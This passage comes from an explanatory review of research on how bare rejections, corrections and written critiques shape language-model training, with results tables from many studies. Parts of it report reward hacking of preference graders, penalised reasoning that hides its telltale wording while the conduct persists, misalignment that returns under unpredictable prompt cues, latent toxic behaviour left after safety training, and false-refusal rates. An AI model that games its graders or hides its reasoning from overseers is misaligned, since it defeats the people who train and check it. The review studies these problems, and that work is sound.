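| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

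The scores for GPT-2 differ from the earlier ones because Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier. The toxic neurons explained the largest share of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2, the model on which the original account was based, but that share was still less than a quarter. When Yang and colleagues counted only neurons whose value vectors clearly promoted toxic words, the share was under 2% in each of the larger models.

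The rest of the effect came from small shifts in almost all neurons. Between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons changed in a way that reduced the toxicity signal in the residual stream, and the others changed in a way that increased it, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced the signal into four groups, according to whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Activations fell in the neurons pointing towards toxicity and rose in those pointing away. Some of the vectors pointing away are toxic vectors with the sign reversed, so their neurons don't encode politeness.

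Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had selected the neurons for moving away from toxicity during training. In a more independent test that used no information from the trained models, they shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that opposed toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, but the edited models were somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences accurately.

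These findings don't contradict the experiment that restored toxicity in GPT-2, because amplifying seven neurons can bring toxic language back even if training didn't reduce it by quieting them. The findings do change the picture of the safeguard, which Yang and colleagues describe as a thin mask spread over the whole network. A small disturbance in many places might break such a mask. But a real change in disposition could also consist of slight adjustments to hundreds of thousands of neurons.

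It is more informative to test whether the change depends on the situation. *MetaSteer* (2026) treats DPO as roughly equivalent to adding one fixed direction to the model's internal state, and points out that such a shift can't represent arbitrary context-dependent behaviour. A fixed shift away from intrusion might make a model more reluctant to discuss routers, but on its own it couldn't distinguish an owner locked out of their router from a neighbour who wants to get into it. The model would have to make that distinction using something it had already learned.

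DPO may not be typical either. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-training methods to three models, then tested how easily a linear probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. DPO made the answers harder to tell apart in two of the models. GRPO, which learns from scores, made them easier to tell apart, as did KTO, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. But PPO, an older method that also learns from scores, made little difference, so the type of feedback doesn't explain the differences between methods. The training data covered general answer quality, and none of the six methods used feedback that included reasons.

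A preference may also reflect something other than what the trainer intended. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that could adjust only a model's interpretable features, to see which ones preference training used. The training relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting compared with those for concepts such as honesty.

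### Written penalties that the model never reads

Graders built from human preferences have blind spots, and long training tends to exploit them, a problem known as reward hacking. One remedy is to write down what is wrong with the answers and let the grader use it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model was trained to reply to patients as a counsellor and, in a separate run, to write short stories, and a preference-based grader scored its answers.

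Every five training steps, another language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and looked for bad habits that the grader seemed to be rewarding. Each time, it could add one penalty to a list, with a title such as "Stacked multi-part questions" and a short description. A judge then checked every new answer against the list and took half a point off the score for each fault. The policy received only the resulting score, so it was still trained by rejection without explanation, although a written critique determined what to reject.

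The reviewing model added 20 penalties over the counselling run, and a penalty was removed if new answers stopped triggering it. Three common faults became much rarer but persisted at low rates to the end: telling patients what they had realised before they had said so, asking several questions at once, and opening with conversational filler. Their persistence fits the earlier finding that a penalty weakens as the model produces fewer examples to penalise. Less common faults, such as heavy use of dashes or assurances that an exercise wouldn't be a burden, vanished within a few steps, but this is less impressive because they started at low rates.

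The effect of a penalty could be narrow. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it rose in the same way at first, even though the list already covered other faults. It fell only after a penalty for conversational filler, which gives "Okay, so" as an example, joined the list at step 47. Penalties for related habits had evidently not taught the model to avoid formulaic replies in general. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the model trained without penalties begins with "Okay" and the one trained with them begins with "Got it." A single example can't show how common such substitutions were, but the probability calculation for a penalty without reasons predicts them.

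Still, the benefit went beyond individual phrases. Without penalties, the model's score on an outside counselling benchmark (scored from 1 to 6) peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 by the end of training, while the grader's score kept rising. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The stories showed the same pattern. These gains were in the quality and manner of replies, in situations much like the training data, so they don't show whether the model would behave differently elsewhere.

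Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the grader. They added about 15,000 pairs in which a good answer without the listed faults was ranked above an answer with them, retrained the grader, and trained a new policy against it. The new policy soon exploited the new grader, mostly through different faults. The original list had correctly identified particular weaknesses in the grader, but after these were removed, training still rewarded the policy for finding others.

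Some habits also spread to the reasoning the model writes before its answer, although the grader never scored that reasoning. In the story-writing run without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. A penalty or reward on the answer can therefore alter ungraded text. Penalising the reasoning directly is risky because it can remove the telltale wording while the conduct continues, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in 2025.

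### Whether the leftovers matter

The GPT-2 experiments don't show that a model with intact toxic neurons still has a toxic disposition. A component that nothing activates in practice may not affect the model's behaviour. Some of the toxic vectors may also help the model to recognise toxic text, since Lee and colleagues found them by comparing them with a classifier trained to do that.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The forum text gave the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, but also made them more toxic before any further training. After DPO, the models trained with forum text were less toxic than those trained without it.

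| Forum text in pretraining | Toxicity before DPO, Toxigen | After DPO, Toxigen | Before DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts | After DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 27.5 | 46.1 | 13.0 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and the column headings name the two sets of test prompts. After training, the model that represented toxicity more clearly was less toxic than the other, presumably because training can steer away from a concept more precisely when the model separates it from other concepts. Someone who inspected only the internals might have predicted the opposite. However, the experiment measured toxic output after training, and a clear representation could still make it easier for someone to restore the behaviour deliberately.

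What remains inside a model matters when ordinary use can bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly badly behaved after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It tested three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training afterwards on helpful and honest answers, and giving the model a prompt during training that accounted for the bad behaviour. All three could appear to work under standard tests, but the same broad misbehaviour returned when the prompt contained certain cues, which the researchers found can be hard to predict. This evidence comes from the models' behaviour, not from inspecting individual neurons, and it bears more directly on disposition than the survival of a vector does. A user may well supply such a cue without knowing it, whereas a tenfold edit to seven neurons won't happen by accident.

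### Models trained with reasons

Like bare rejection and correction, training with reasons may leave a model able to produce its old behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small and medium-sized models on reasoning that stronger models had written about whether requests complied with safety policies. The trained models learned to reason in this way but still gave some harmful answers, often after a passage of reasoning. For a significant fraction of the harmful prompts on which a model failed, more than half of its eight attempts were safe.

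The researchers then fed the same answers to each model before and after training and compared the internal states. The two versions were more alike on harmful answers than on safe ones, which suggests that the harmful answers came from habits the model had before training. The researchers therefore had the trained model write eight answers and chose the one on which the two versions differed most. Successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge also dropped. The pattern persisted after a further round of reinforcement learning.

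The similarity measure can't prove where a harmful answer came from, because training on refusals would naturally change how a model processes refusals more than how it processes other outputs. Every model in the experiment was trained on reasoning, so the experiment shows that such training can leave a residue, but not whether it leaves less than training without reasoning.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compare the internals of models trained with and without reasons. They started from pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned each on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts. One version of each model learned only the responses. Another learned the same task with reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o before each decision. A third used ORPO, a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, with a somewhat different set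 of prompts.

The researchers averaged each model's internal states over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the model's refusal direction. In all three families, the two methods without reasoning produced directions more similar to each other than to the direction learned with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers without reasoning, whereas with reasoning it built up gradually.

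In Nguyen and colleagues' patching experiments on the Llama model trained with reasoning, the neurons of the final layer had by far the largest effect on refusal, so the computation wasn't evenly spread. This complicates their interpretation of the gradual rise as a sign that reasoning spreads refusal through the network. The rise might also reflect timing, because the researchers measured the model's response to prompts, and a model that reasons in writing has less need to settle on a refusal while reading the prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal in four other reasoning models was less cleanly localised than earlier work on ordinary chat models had suggested.

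Adding reasoning cut successful attacks on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests tried with several kinds of disguise, from 34.3% to 6.7% in Llama and from 31.0% to 7.9% in Gemma. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts unlike the training data, the gains were only 2.5 and 5.6 points, and Qwen did no better with reasoning than without. False refusals fell in all three models, most sharply in Gemma, from 36.0% to 0.8%. Models trained on preferred and rejected answers resisted attacks better than models with added reasoning in every comparison, but their false refusal rate remained about a third.

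These results make it likely that reasons change how a model arrives at a refusal, and they count against the idea that all safety training produces the same refusal mechanism. But Nguyen and colleagues mapped only the mechanism for refusing, so they did not measure how much of the mechanism for complying remained. They also had no version trained on rejection without reasons. To compare what remains, researchers would need an experiment closer to the GPT-2 one. They would train two models on the same answers, giving reasons to only one, and then try to reactivate the old behaviour in both by the same method.

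## Experiments that replace the critique with a bare verdict

One way to measure what a critique contributes is to remove it and keep everything else the same. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the critique step of Constitutional AI. They had models of several sizes rewrite their harmful answers with and without criticising them first. A 52-billion-parameter model trained on people's judgements of which answers were less harmful then scored both sets of revisions. Small models' revisions scored better when they followed a critique. For large models, the researchers saw no noticeable difference, although the revisions that followed a critique still scored very slightly higher.

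Anthropic's researchers also read some of the largest model's critiques. Some were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions that followed were still generally less harmful than the original answers, so the large model apparently didn't need its critique to find the problem. Anthropic kept the critique step anyway, partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

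The model that skipped the critique still received a written instruction, for example to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. For the answer recommending VeryEasyHack, that instruction covers most of what the critique covered. So the experiment removed the reason specific to the answer but kept the general one, and it had no condition in which the model learned only that its answer was bad. Bai and colleagues also scored only the revisions. They didn't train a separate model on each set, so they couldn't see whether the two models would have behaved differently. Even so, experiments of this kind rarely measure conduct, as this one did. The later ones measure skill at mathematics, puzzles, code or writing.

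### What a comment adds to a second attempt

A model that revises an essay after reading a comment may improve it because of the comment or just because it made a second attempt. Scheurer and colleagues had already seen summaries improve without any feedback. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, separated the two effects. Qwen3-8B's first responses to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, scored 72.33 on average. The model then revised every response under four conditions.

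| Feedback before the revision | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every response | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| A critique of some other response | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| A critique of this response | 75.11 | 2.78 |

The shuffled critiques in the third row came from the same critic and had the same style as the matched ones, but they were about the wrong text. They helped less than no critique, so detailed feedback is useful only if it fits the response. A second attempt alone would have produced about a third of the matched critiques' gain, and the rest came from their content.

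During training, the critic behind these results wrote four critiques of each response, and the 8B model revised the response using each one. A judge then rewarded critiques that identified a real weakness, that the model acted on, and that improved what they targeted. An off-the-shelf 120-billion-parameter critic without this training produced a gain of only 1.49 points, half a point more than general advice did.

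Feedback from a stronger critic can even be too demanding. In one example, a model had to revise a martial-arts story built around calligraphy. An 8B critic's feedback was to add a former rival and give the mentor a larger role, and the model did both. A 32B critic's feedback was to redesign the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue together. A judge rated the 32B critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the model adopted only isolated pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following the feedback, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critique.

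Kim and colleagues ran the four-way comparison without changing the model's weights. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, pairing each improved revision with the response it replaced. The model's first attempts rose to 75.96 with the tailored critic and 75.41 with the off-the-shelf critic, a gap of 0.55 points, compared with 1.29 between the two critics' revisions. Selection probably explains some of the narrowing, because the researchers trained only on revisions that a judge preferred to the originals, which removed many of the cases where a critique failed. Human readers saw a clearer difference, preferring the writing of the model trained with the tailored critic on 35 of 50 prompts and the other model's on 7. The researchers didn't train a model on revisions made with general or shuffled advice, so the controls don't show whether a critique's specific content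 affects what the model learns from training.

### From a better revision to a better model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, tested how the swap affects the trained model. They began with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning with scores alone. It still failed all four attempts on 29% of the training problems. They gave it feedback on these failures and asked it to try again.

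Their three kinds of feedback closely match the ladder from rejection to explanation. The bare rejection stated only that the model's solution was incorrect. The correction added the right final answer, without any working. The explanatory critique, written by another model, went through the solution step by step. The model then solved 7.05% of the problems it had failed after bare rejection and, oddly, no more after the correction (6.88%). After the explanatory critique it solved 55.37%, although the researchers counted only about 60% of the critiques as valid.

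Zhang and colleagues built a variant of GRPO called Critique-GRPO to train on these retries. The model attempts each problem several times, and if every attempt fails, it receives feedback and tries again. The procedure then adds some of the new attempts to the group, choosing correct ones first, and scores every attempt as right or wrong. A correct retry gives the model something to learn from in a group that would otherwise have taught it nothing. The update raises the probability of that retry given the original problem without the critique, and gives extra weight to words in the retry to which the model had assigned a low probability.

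The paper reports eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. Averaging the two kinds separately gives the following percentages.

| Feedback for the retries | Qwen2.5-7B, all | Mathematics | Other | Qwen3-8B, all | Mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retries (best score-only method) | 42.7 | 41.3 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| Bare rejection | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 59.3 |
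| Correction | 45.3 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| Explanatory critique | 47.1 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 59.5 |

Retrying after a bare rejection beat the best score-only method by 2.0 points on one model and 1.6 on the other. Explanations added a further 2.5 and 2.2 points, a small gain compared with the eightfold difference in the share of problems rescued.

The gain from explanation was also mostly limited to subjects close to the training material. Explanatory critiques beat bare rejection by about three and a half points in mathematics, but by half a point or less in the other subjects. For Qwen2.5-7B, part of the gap in mathematics comes from only five more correct answers, three on one small competition test and two on another.

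How the training used the retries mattered at least as much as the feedback. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, language feedback and the selection of better retries together raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 42.7 to 44.0. Giving extra weight to unlikely words then raised it to 47.1. That last step depends on successful retries, which the critiques help produce, so part of its gain is due to the critiques. But comparing only the finished method with GRPO would overstate their effect.

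Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a bare verdict, but used different training methods. In their set-up, called reinforcement learning from text feedback, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers each problem, receives a critique from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and then answers again. Rewarding both answers had barely improved the first, so the researchers developed two ways to carry the critique's benefit over to the first answer.

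One is self-distillation, which trains the model to give its second answer straight away. The weight on each second answer $y'_i$ is its own score minus the average score of the first answers:

$$A_i = r(x, y'_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j).$$

The choice of average matters. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and the critiques then make every second answer correct. Comparing each second answer with the average of the second answers would give it a weight of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the critiques. Comparing it with the average of the first answers instead gives it a weight of +0.75.

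The other method, feedback modelling, adds a loss for predicting the critique $c$, $-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$. Song and colleagues justify this with an idealised analysis of early training. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs on the order of a thousand attempts before the reward gives a reliable direction for improvement, but every failed attempt comes with a critique it can learn to predict.

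| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

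The first three tests are logic and search puzzles. In Knights and Knaves, the model must work out which speakers always lie. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and LitBench tests story writing. The gains are very large on the puzzles but only a few points on mathematics. This difference is plausible if a critique of one puzzle explains a method that works for all the others, since every Knights and Knaves problem has the same structure. Binary Matrix is an exception to the claim that rewarding both attempts isn't enough, because doing so raised the accuracy of first answers from near zero to 95%.

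These comparisons don't isolate the effect of explanation. The critic was almost thirty times the size of the learner, so its critiques could have passed on knowledge that the learner lacked. Two-attempt GRPO had access to these critiques, but one-attempt GRPO did not. Song and colleagues ran a fairer test by replacing the critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation worked better with the full critique on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. With ordinary two-attempt GRPO, the swap made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves, because nothing in that training transferred the critique's benefit to first answers. The researchers didn't try the swap with feedback modelling, though a model trained to predict a stock sentence could learn little from it beyond whether its answer was right.

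### Locating the mistake

A critique might help because it contains more information than a score, or because it lets the training procedure change only the faulty part of an answer. Hübotter and colleagues tried to separate these. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), weights each word of the original answer by how much the feedback $f$ raises or lowers its probability. The full loss covers every word the model might have written at each position $t$:

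$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

The procedure holds the model's distribution with feedback fixed and moves its distribution without feedback towards it. In the example where the comment was "Don't include n", the feedback made the faulty end of the range less probable and made words that would have left *n* out more probable. A bare penalty on the same answer would have shifted the freed probability to whatever the model already favoured.

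On 131 recent programming contest problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. To find out why, the researchers averaged SDPO's signal over each answer, so that every word received the same weight, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than the full method, so the feedback helped even without locating the fault, and locating it helped further.

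But little of this feedback was explanatory critique. Most of it was what a programming website displays after a failed submission, such as a division-by-zero error with a line number and the input that caused it. This shows what went wrong and often where, but not why the approach was mistaken. If the model had solved the same problem in another attempt, the prompt contained that solution instead, which is a correction. Hübotter and colleagues compared these kinds of information after 60 training steps.

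| What the model saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error output only | 39.9% |
| Its own correct solution only | 42.6% |
| Error output and correct solution | 48.3% |
| Both, with the original attempt repeated | 44.5% |

GRPO reached 41.2% in a somewhat longer run, so neither correct solutions nor error output alone clearly beat a score. Using both did, probably because they cover different problems. Correct solutions are available only for problems the model can sometimes solve, and error output is available for the rest. SDPO also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use, by 70.2% to 66.6% on average, using the model's own successful attempts and no written feedback. A good part of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from using corrections well.

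*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested the wording of the feedback more directly. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes solutions, a larger teacher model assigns a probability to each word, and the student is trained towards those probabilities. The paper's experiments showed that this can go wrong because the teacher tended to continue the student's mistakes. On problems it could usually solve, the teacher succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% when it took over near the end of a student's incorrect solution. Yet when the researchers asked it to list the errors in such solutions, between 73% and 81% of those it listed were genuine.

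Their method, CriticOPD, uses that ability. The teacher lists the errors in a failed solution. The student keeps its text up to the last error, reads the critique and the correct answer, and rewrites the rest. The teacher scores the new ending with the critique in view, and the student learns to write it without the critique. Across six sets of mathematics problems, a student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 54.7% with this method, compared with 50.1% with ordinary distillation. The researchers then varied the feedback, with one training run for each version.

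| Feedback to the student | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57 | |
| Critique only | 53.72 | −0.85 |
| Generic message | 53.11 | −1.46 |
| Correct answer only | 48.67 | −5.90 |
| None (ordinary distillation) | 50.18 | −4.39 |

Replacing the critique with the generic message "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." kept two thirds of the improvement over ordinary distillation. The replacement lowered the score by 1.78 points on average over three runs, so the full critique's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the benefit didn't seem to depend on explaining the errors.

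However, the student given the generic message received more than a bare rejection. The critic still read each failed solution, and the student restarted just after the last error the critic had found, so it had the benefit of the critic's diagnosis without seeing it. A cleaner control would have restarted the student at a random point.

It is also unclear how much the generic message itself contributed. Another method used no feedback and only limited training solutions to about 8,000 tokens. It averaged 52.55 over three runs, almost the same as the 52.87 for generic feedback. Both methods led the student to write longer solutions than ordinary distillation did, and longer reasoning may account for much of their gain. Specific critiques scored higher than generic messages only when the students could write up to 32,000 tokens. When the researchers counted any response over 16,000 tokens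 as wrong, the student trained with critiques scored 50.32 and the one trained with generic messages scored 50.86.

Correcting the student model with only the right answer led to worse results than ordinary distillation. The researchers suggest that a student given the answer but not the mistake reaches that answer without a sound derivation, and then learns to do the same in general. Zhang and colleagues had found a small benefit from supplying the answer, perhaps because their model so rarely used it that few unsound solutions entered the training data.

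The critique's content also helped the teacher distinguish corrections from repeated errors. At 132 restart points, the researchers compared one continuation that repeated the student's error with one that corrected it. The teacher's scoring favoured the correction by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it. Most of the increase came in the first 32 tokens, where the student had to change course.

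### When explanations fail to help

The ranking of the methods changes from study to study. In the CriticOPD comparison, the 1.7B student scored 31.9% after Critique-GRPO, down from 34.1% before training and far below the 45.4% it reached with GRPO. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran several methods with GPT-4o as the critic and got nearly the opposite result. On Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO averaged 42.8%, ahead of GRPO at 39.6%, while SDPO and feedback modelling fell slightly below GRPO. On a newer 4B model, all three beat GRPO.

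Each of these studies found its own method best, so some of the disagreement may reflect how much effort the researchers spent tuning competing methods. The studies also used different students, critics and tasks. SDPO was designed for feedback such as error messages from running code, but Li and colleagues tested it on mathematics with comments from a language model.

Critique quality matters a great deal. Li and colleagues trained the 4B model with feedback from critics of different strengths. GRPO, which used no critic feedback, averaged 61.2%.

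| Critic | SDPO | Song and colleagues' method | Critique-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.2 |
| The untrained 4B model itself | 60.1 | 59.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.8 | 63.7 |

With the weakest critic, all three methods in the table did worse than a plain score. All three did better only with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues' own method beat GRPO with every critic, scoring 61.3% with the weakest and 68.4% with the strongest. It gives feedback only when all attempts fail and trains only on improvements that an automatic checker confirms, which should limit the damage from bad advice. However, their experiments had no bare-verdict condition, and when they removed the feedback, they also removed the extra attempts.

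When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B criticise its own work during training, it averaged 68.1%, almost the same as the 68.3% it reached with an outside critic. This is evidence that critiques can help without passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

The model in training must also be able to use the feedback. SDPO beat GRPO by a wide margin at 8 billion parameters and only slightly in the smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5B model from the older Qwen2.5 series. Adding GRPO's score to SDPO's training signal helped the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly hurt the 8B one. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, critiques helped small models and made little difference to large ones. The two findings are compatible if a critique helps when it gives a model information that it lacks and can use. A large model in 2022 could presumably tell without a critique that breaking into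 a neighbour's wifi is harmful, but a model of any size has to see the error to know which hidden input crashed its program.

Training on feedback can make a model worse even when the feedback is good and the model understands it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* proves this with a choice between three answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose a model gives the excellent answer 10% of the time, the mediocre one 60% and the bad one 30%, and that with feedback in its prompt these become 50%, 1% and 49%. The feedback raises the average score from 0.40 to 0.505. But the mediocre answer's probability changes most, so a small training step towards the model with feedback mainly makes that answer less likely. About a third of the probability it loses goes to the excellent answer and two thirds to the bad one, so the average score falls.

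A bare penalty can shift probability to something worse through the same mechanism. This may also help explain why, in the paper's experiments on biology questions, the share of problems that an SDPO-trained model could solve in 16 tries dropped noticeably after about 100 training steps.

### Skill at a task and tendencies in conduct

On mathematics and writing tasks, the fairest comparisons suggest that a relevant explanation raises scores about two points more than a bare verdict or a generic comment does, provided that the critic is good and the model can use its advice. The difference may be much larger on puzzles that share one method. These figures are for skill and are not a reliable guide to conduct, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

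A verdict is more informative in mathematics than in conduct. Marking a solution incorrect makes it clear that the trainer wants a correct one, but a bare rejection of the wifi answer leaves open what the trainer objected to. Because an explanation removes more ambiguity in conduct, replacing it with a bare verdict could do more damage there. On the other hand, a capable model can already state that breaking into networks is usually illegal, whereas it can't identify where its algebra went wrong. If the problem is that the model helps anyway, a critique that states the law adds no new information. The experiments on skill can't show which of these considerations is stronger.

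Most of these methods also discard the critique before the final update. Critique-GRPO, CriticOPD and both kinds of self-distillation train the model to produce a better answer, or to assign one a higher probability, given only the original problem. That is enough in mathematics, where a correct derivation contains its own reasons, but a polite refusal may not contain any. A model could learn to refuse the wifi request from a revision that a critique had improved, yet understand privacy no better than a model trained on the same refusal from another source. Feedback modelling is the exception, since it trains the model on the text of the critique.

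There is also little sign that the benefits extend much beyond the tasks used in training. Hübotter and colleagues tested their programming models on following instructions, answering difficult requests, creative writing and general knowledge. The average fell from 43.5 before training to 42.4 after SDPO, which uses feedback, and to 41.8 after GRPO, which uses only scores. CriticOPD's student averaged 70.7% on tests outside mathematics, compared with 70.5% after ordinary distillation.

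However, these tests measure ability in other subjects, and a lesson about algebra can't supply missing facts about chemistry. A disposition such as respect for privacy might carry over more easily, for example from wifi to email, because the model already knows what both are. Weak transfer of skill is therefore only weak evidence that dispositions don't transfer.

The closest thing to a general tendency in these experiments is recovery from mistakes. The researchers gave CriticOPD's trained student the beginnings of solutions to problems from a collection it hadn't trained on. When the beginning was incorrect, it succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often than a student trained by ordinary distillation, and about 4 points more often when it took over late in the solution. When the beginning was correct, the two did equally well. CriticOPD's student had apparently become a little more likely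 to correct course after an error, even on unfamiliar problems. But the researchers didn't give this test to the student trained with the generic message. That student had also practised rewriting solutions from just after an error, and might have learned to recover in the same way without being given explanations.

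## Training on the text of the critique

A trainer can teach a model to write the critique itself, rather than use the critique to get a better answer. Song and colleagues did this as a secondary objective alongside a reward, while Zeng and colleagues based their whole method on it. Their tasks measure skill at using tools, although this includes following a company's written policy.

### Agents that learn to explain their mistakes

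In the customer-service tasks, a model reads an airline's or retailer's rules, talks to a simulated customer and calls tools that change bookings or orders. In the web shop, it searches and clicks until it buys something. Zeng and colleagues had each model attempt every training task 16 times. They gave the expert, Google's Gemma 4 31B, privileged information about each task. In customer service this was the reference solution and scoring criteria, and in the shop it was the target product. They told the expert to let harmless steps pass. Each critique was one sentence in the first person, in the style of "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation".

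The steps that the expert approved stayed in the training data as ordinary examples, at a tenth of the weight. Without them, one model's success rate dropped from 60.3% to 53.2%.

The researchers trained some versions of the model with the mistake left in the conversation, teaching them to reply with a correction, a critique or both. For another version, they deleted the mistake and taught the model to take the right action in its place. The tests used 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping requests from outside the training data. These are the success rates in percent.

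| Task and model | Untrained | Correction, mistake deleted | Correction, mistake kept | Critique | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Shop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
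| Shop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Shop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Shop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

With the mistake kept in both versions, the critique led the correction by an average of 5.0 points. The average falls to 3.1 without Nemotron's 17.7-point gap in the shop. Several of the other gaps could be chance, because there were few test tasks. But all eight gaps favoured the critique. If the two kinds of training were equally good, that would happen only about once in 256 tries, or somewhat more often because the results share tasks and an expert.

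The critique-only models never trained on the correct action for any step they had got wrong. They learned to state the fault, and then acted better in conversations where nobody asked for a critique. A habit of writing critiques would not by itself have produced that improvement.

However, the critiques did convey some of the correction. A sentence such as "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color" makes it fairly clear that the color should be selected first. The expert's instructions for the shop also listed a handful of common errors with a remedy for each, so its critiques presumably repeated a few general rules, whereas a correction at the same step specifies one button on one page. That may be why Nemotron, which was initially the weakest model at shopping, improved so much there.

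### Other explanations for the gain

Keeping the mistake in the conversation can't explain the 5.0 points, because both versions kept it. It could still explain part of the lead over the version that deleted the mistake. The two correction columns isolate this effect, which was a gain of 5.5 points for Nemotron on both sets of tasks and averaged almost exactly zero for the Gemma models.

The amount of training text is harder to rule out. A correction in the shop is a single short line, such as a click on a button, while a critique is a full sentence. The training objective is summed over tokens, so a longer target has more influence on the weights. Zeng and colleagues did not compare corrections and critiques of equal length. In customer service, a correction is often a whole message or a tool call with several arguments, so the difference in length should be smaller. If length explained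 the critique's advantage, that advantage should be smaller too. Among the Gemma models, though, it was slightly larger in customer service (4.0 points) than in the shop (2.8), which counts somewhat against this explanation.

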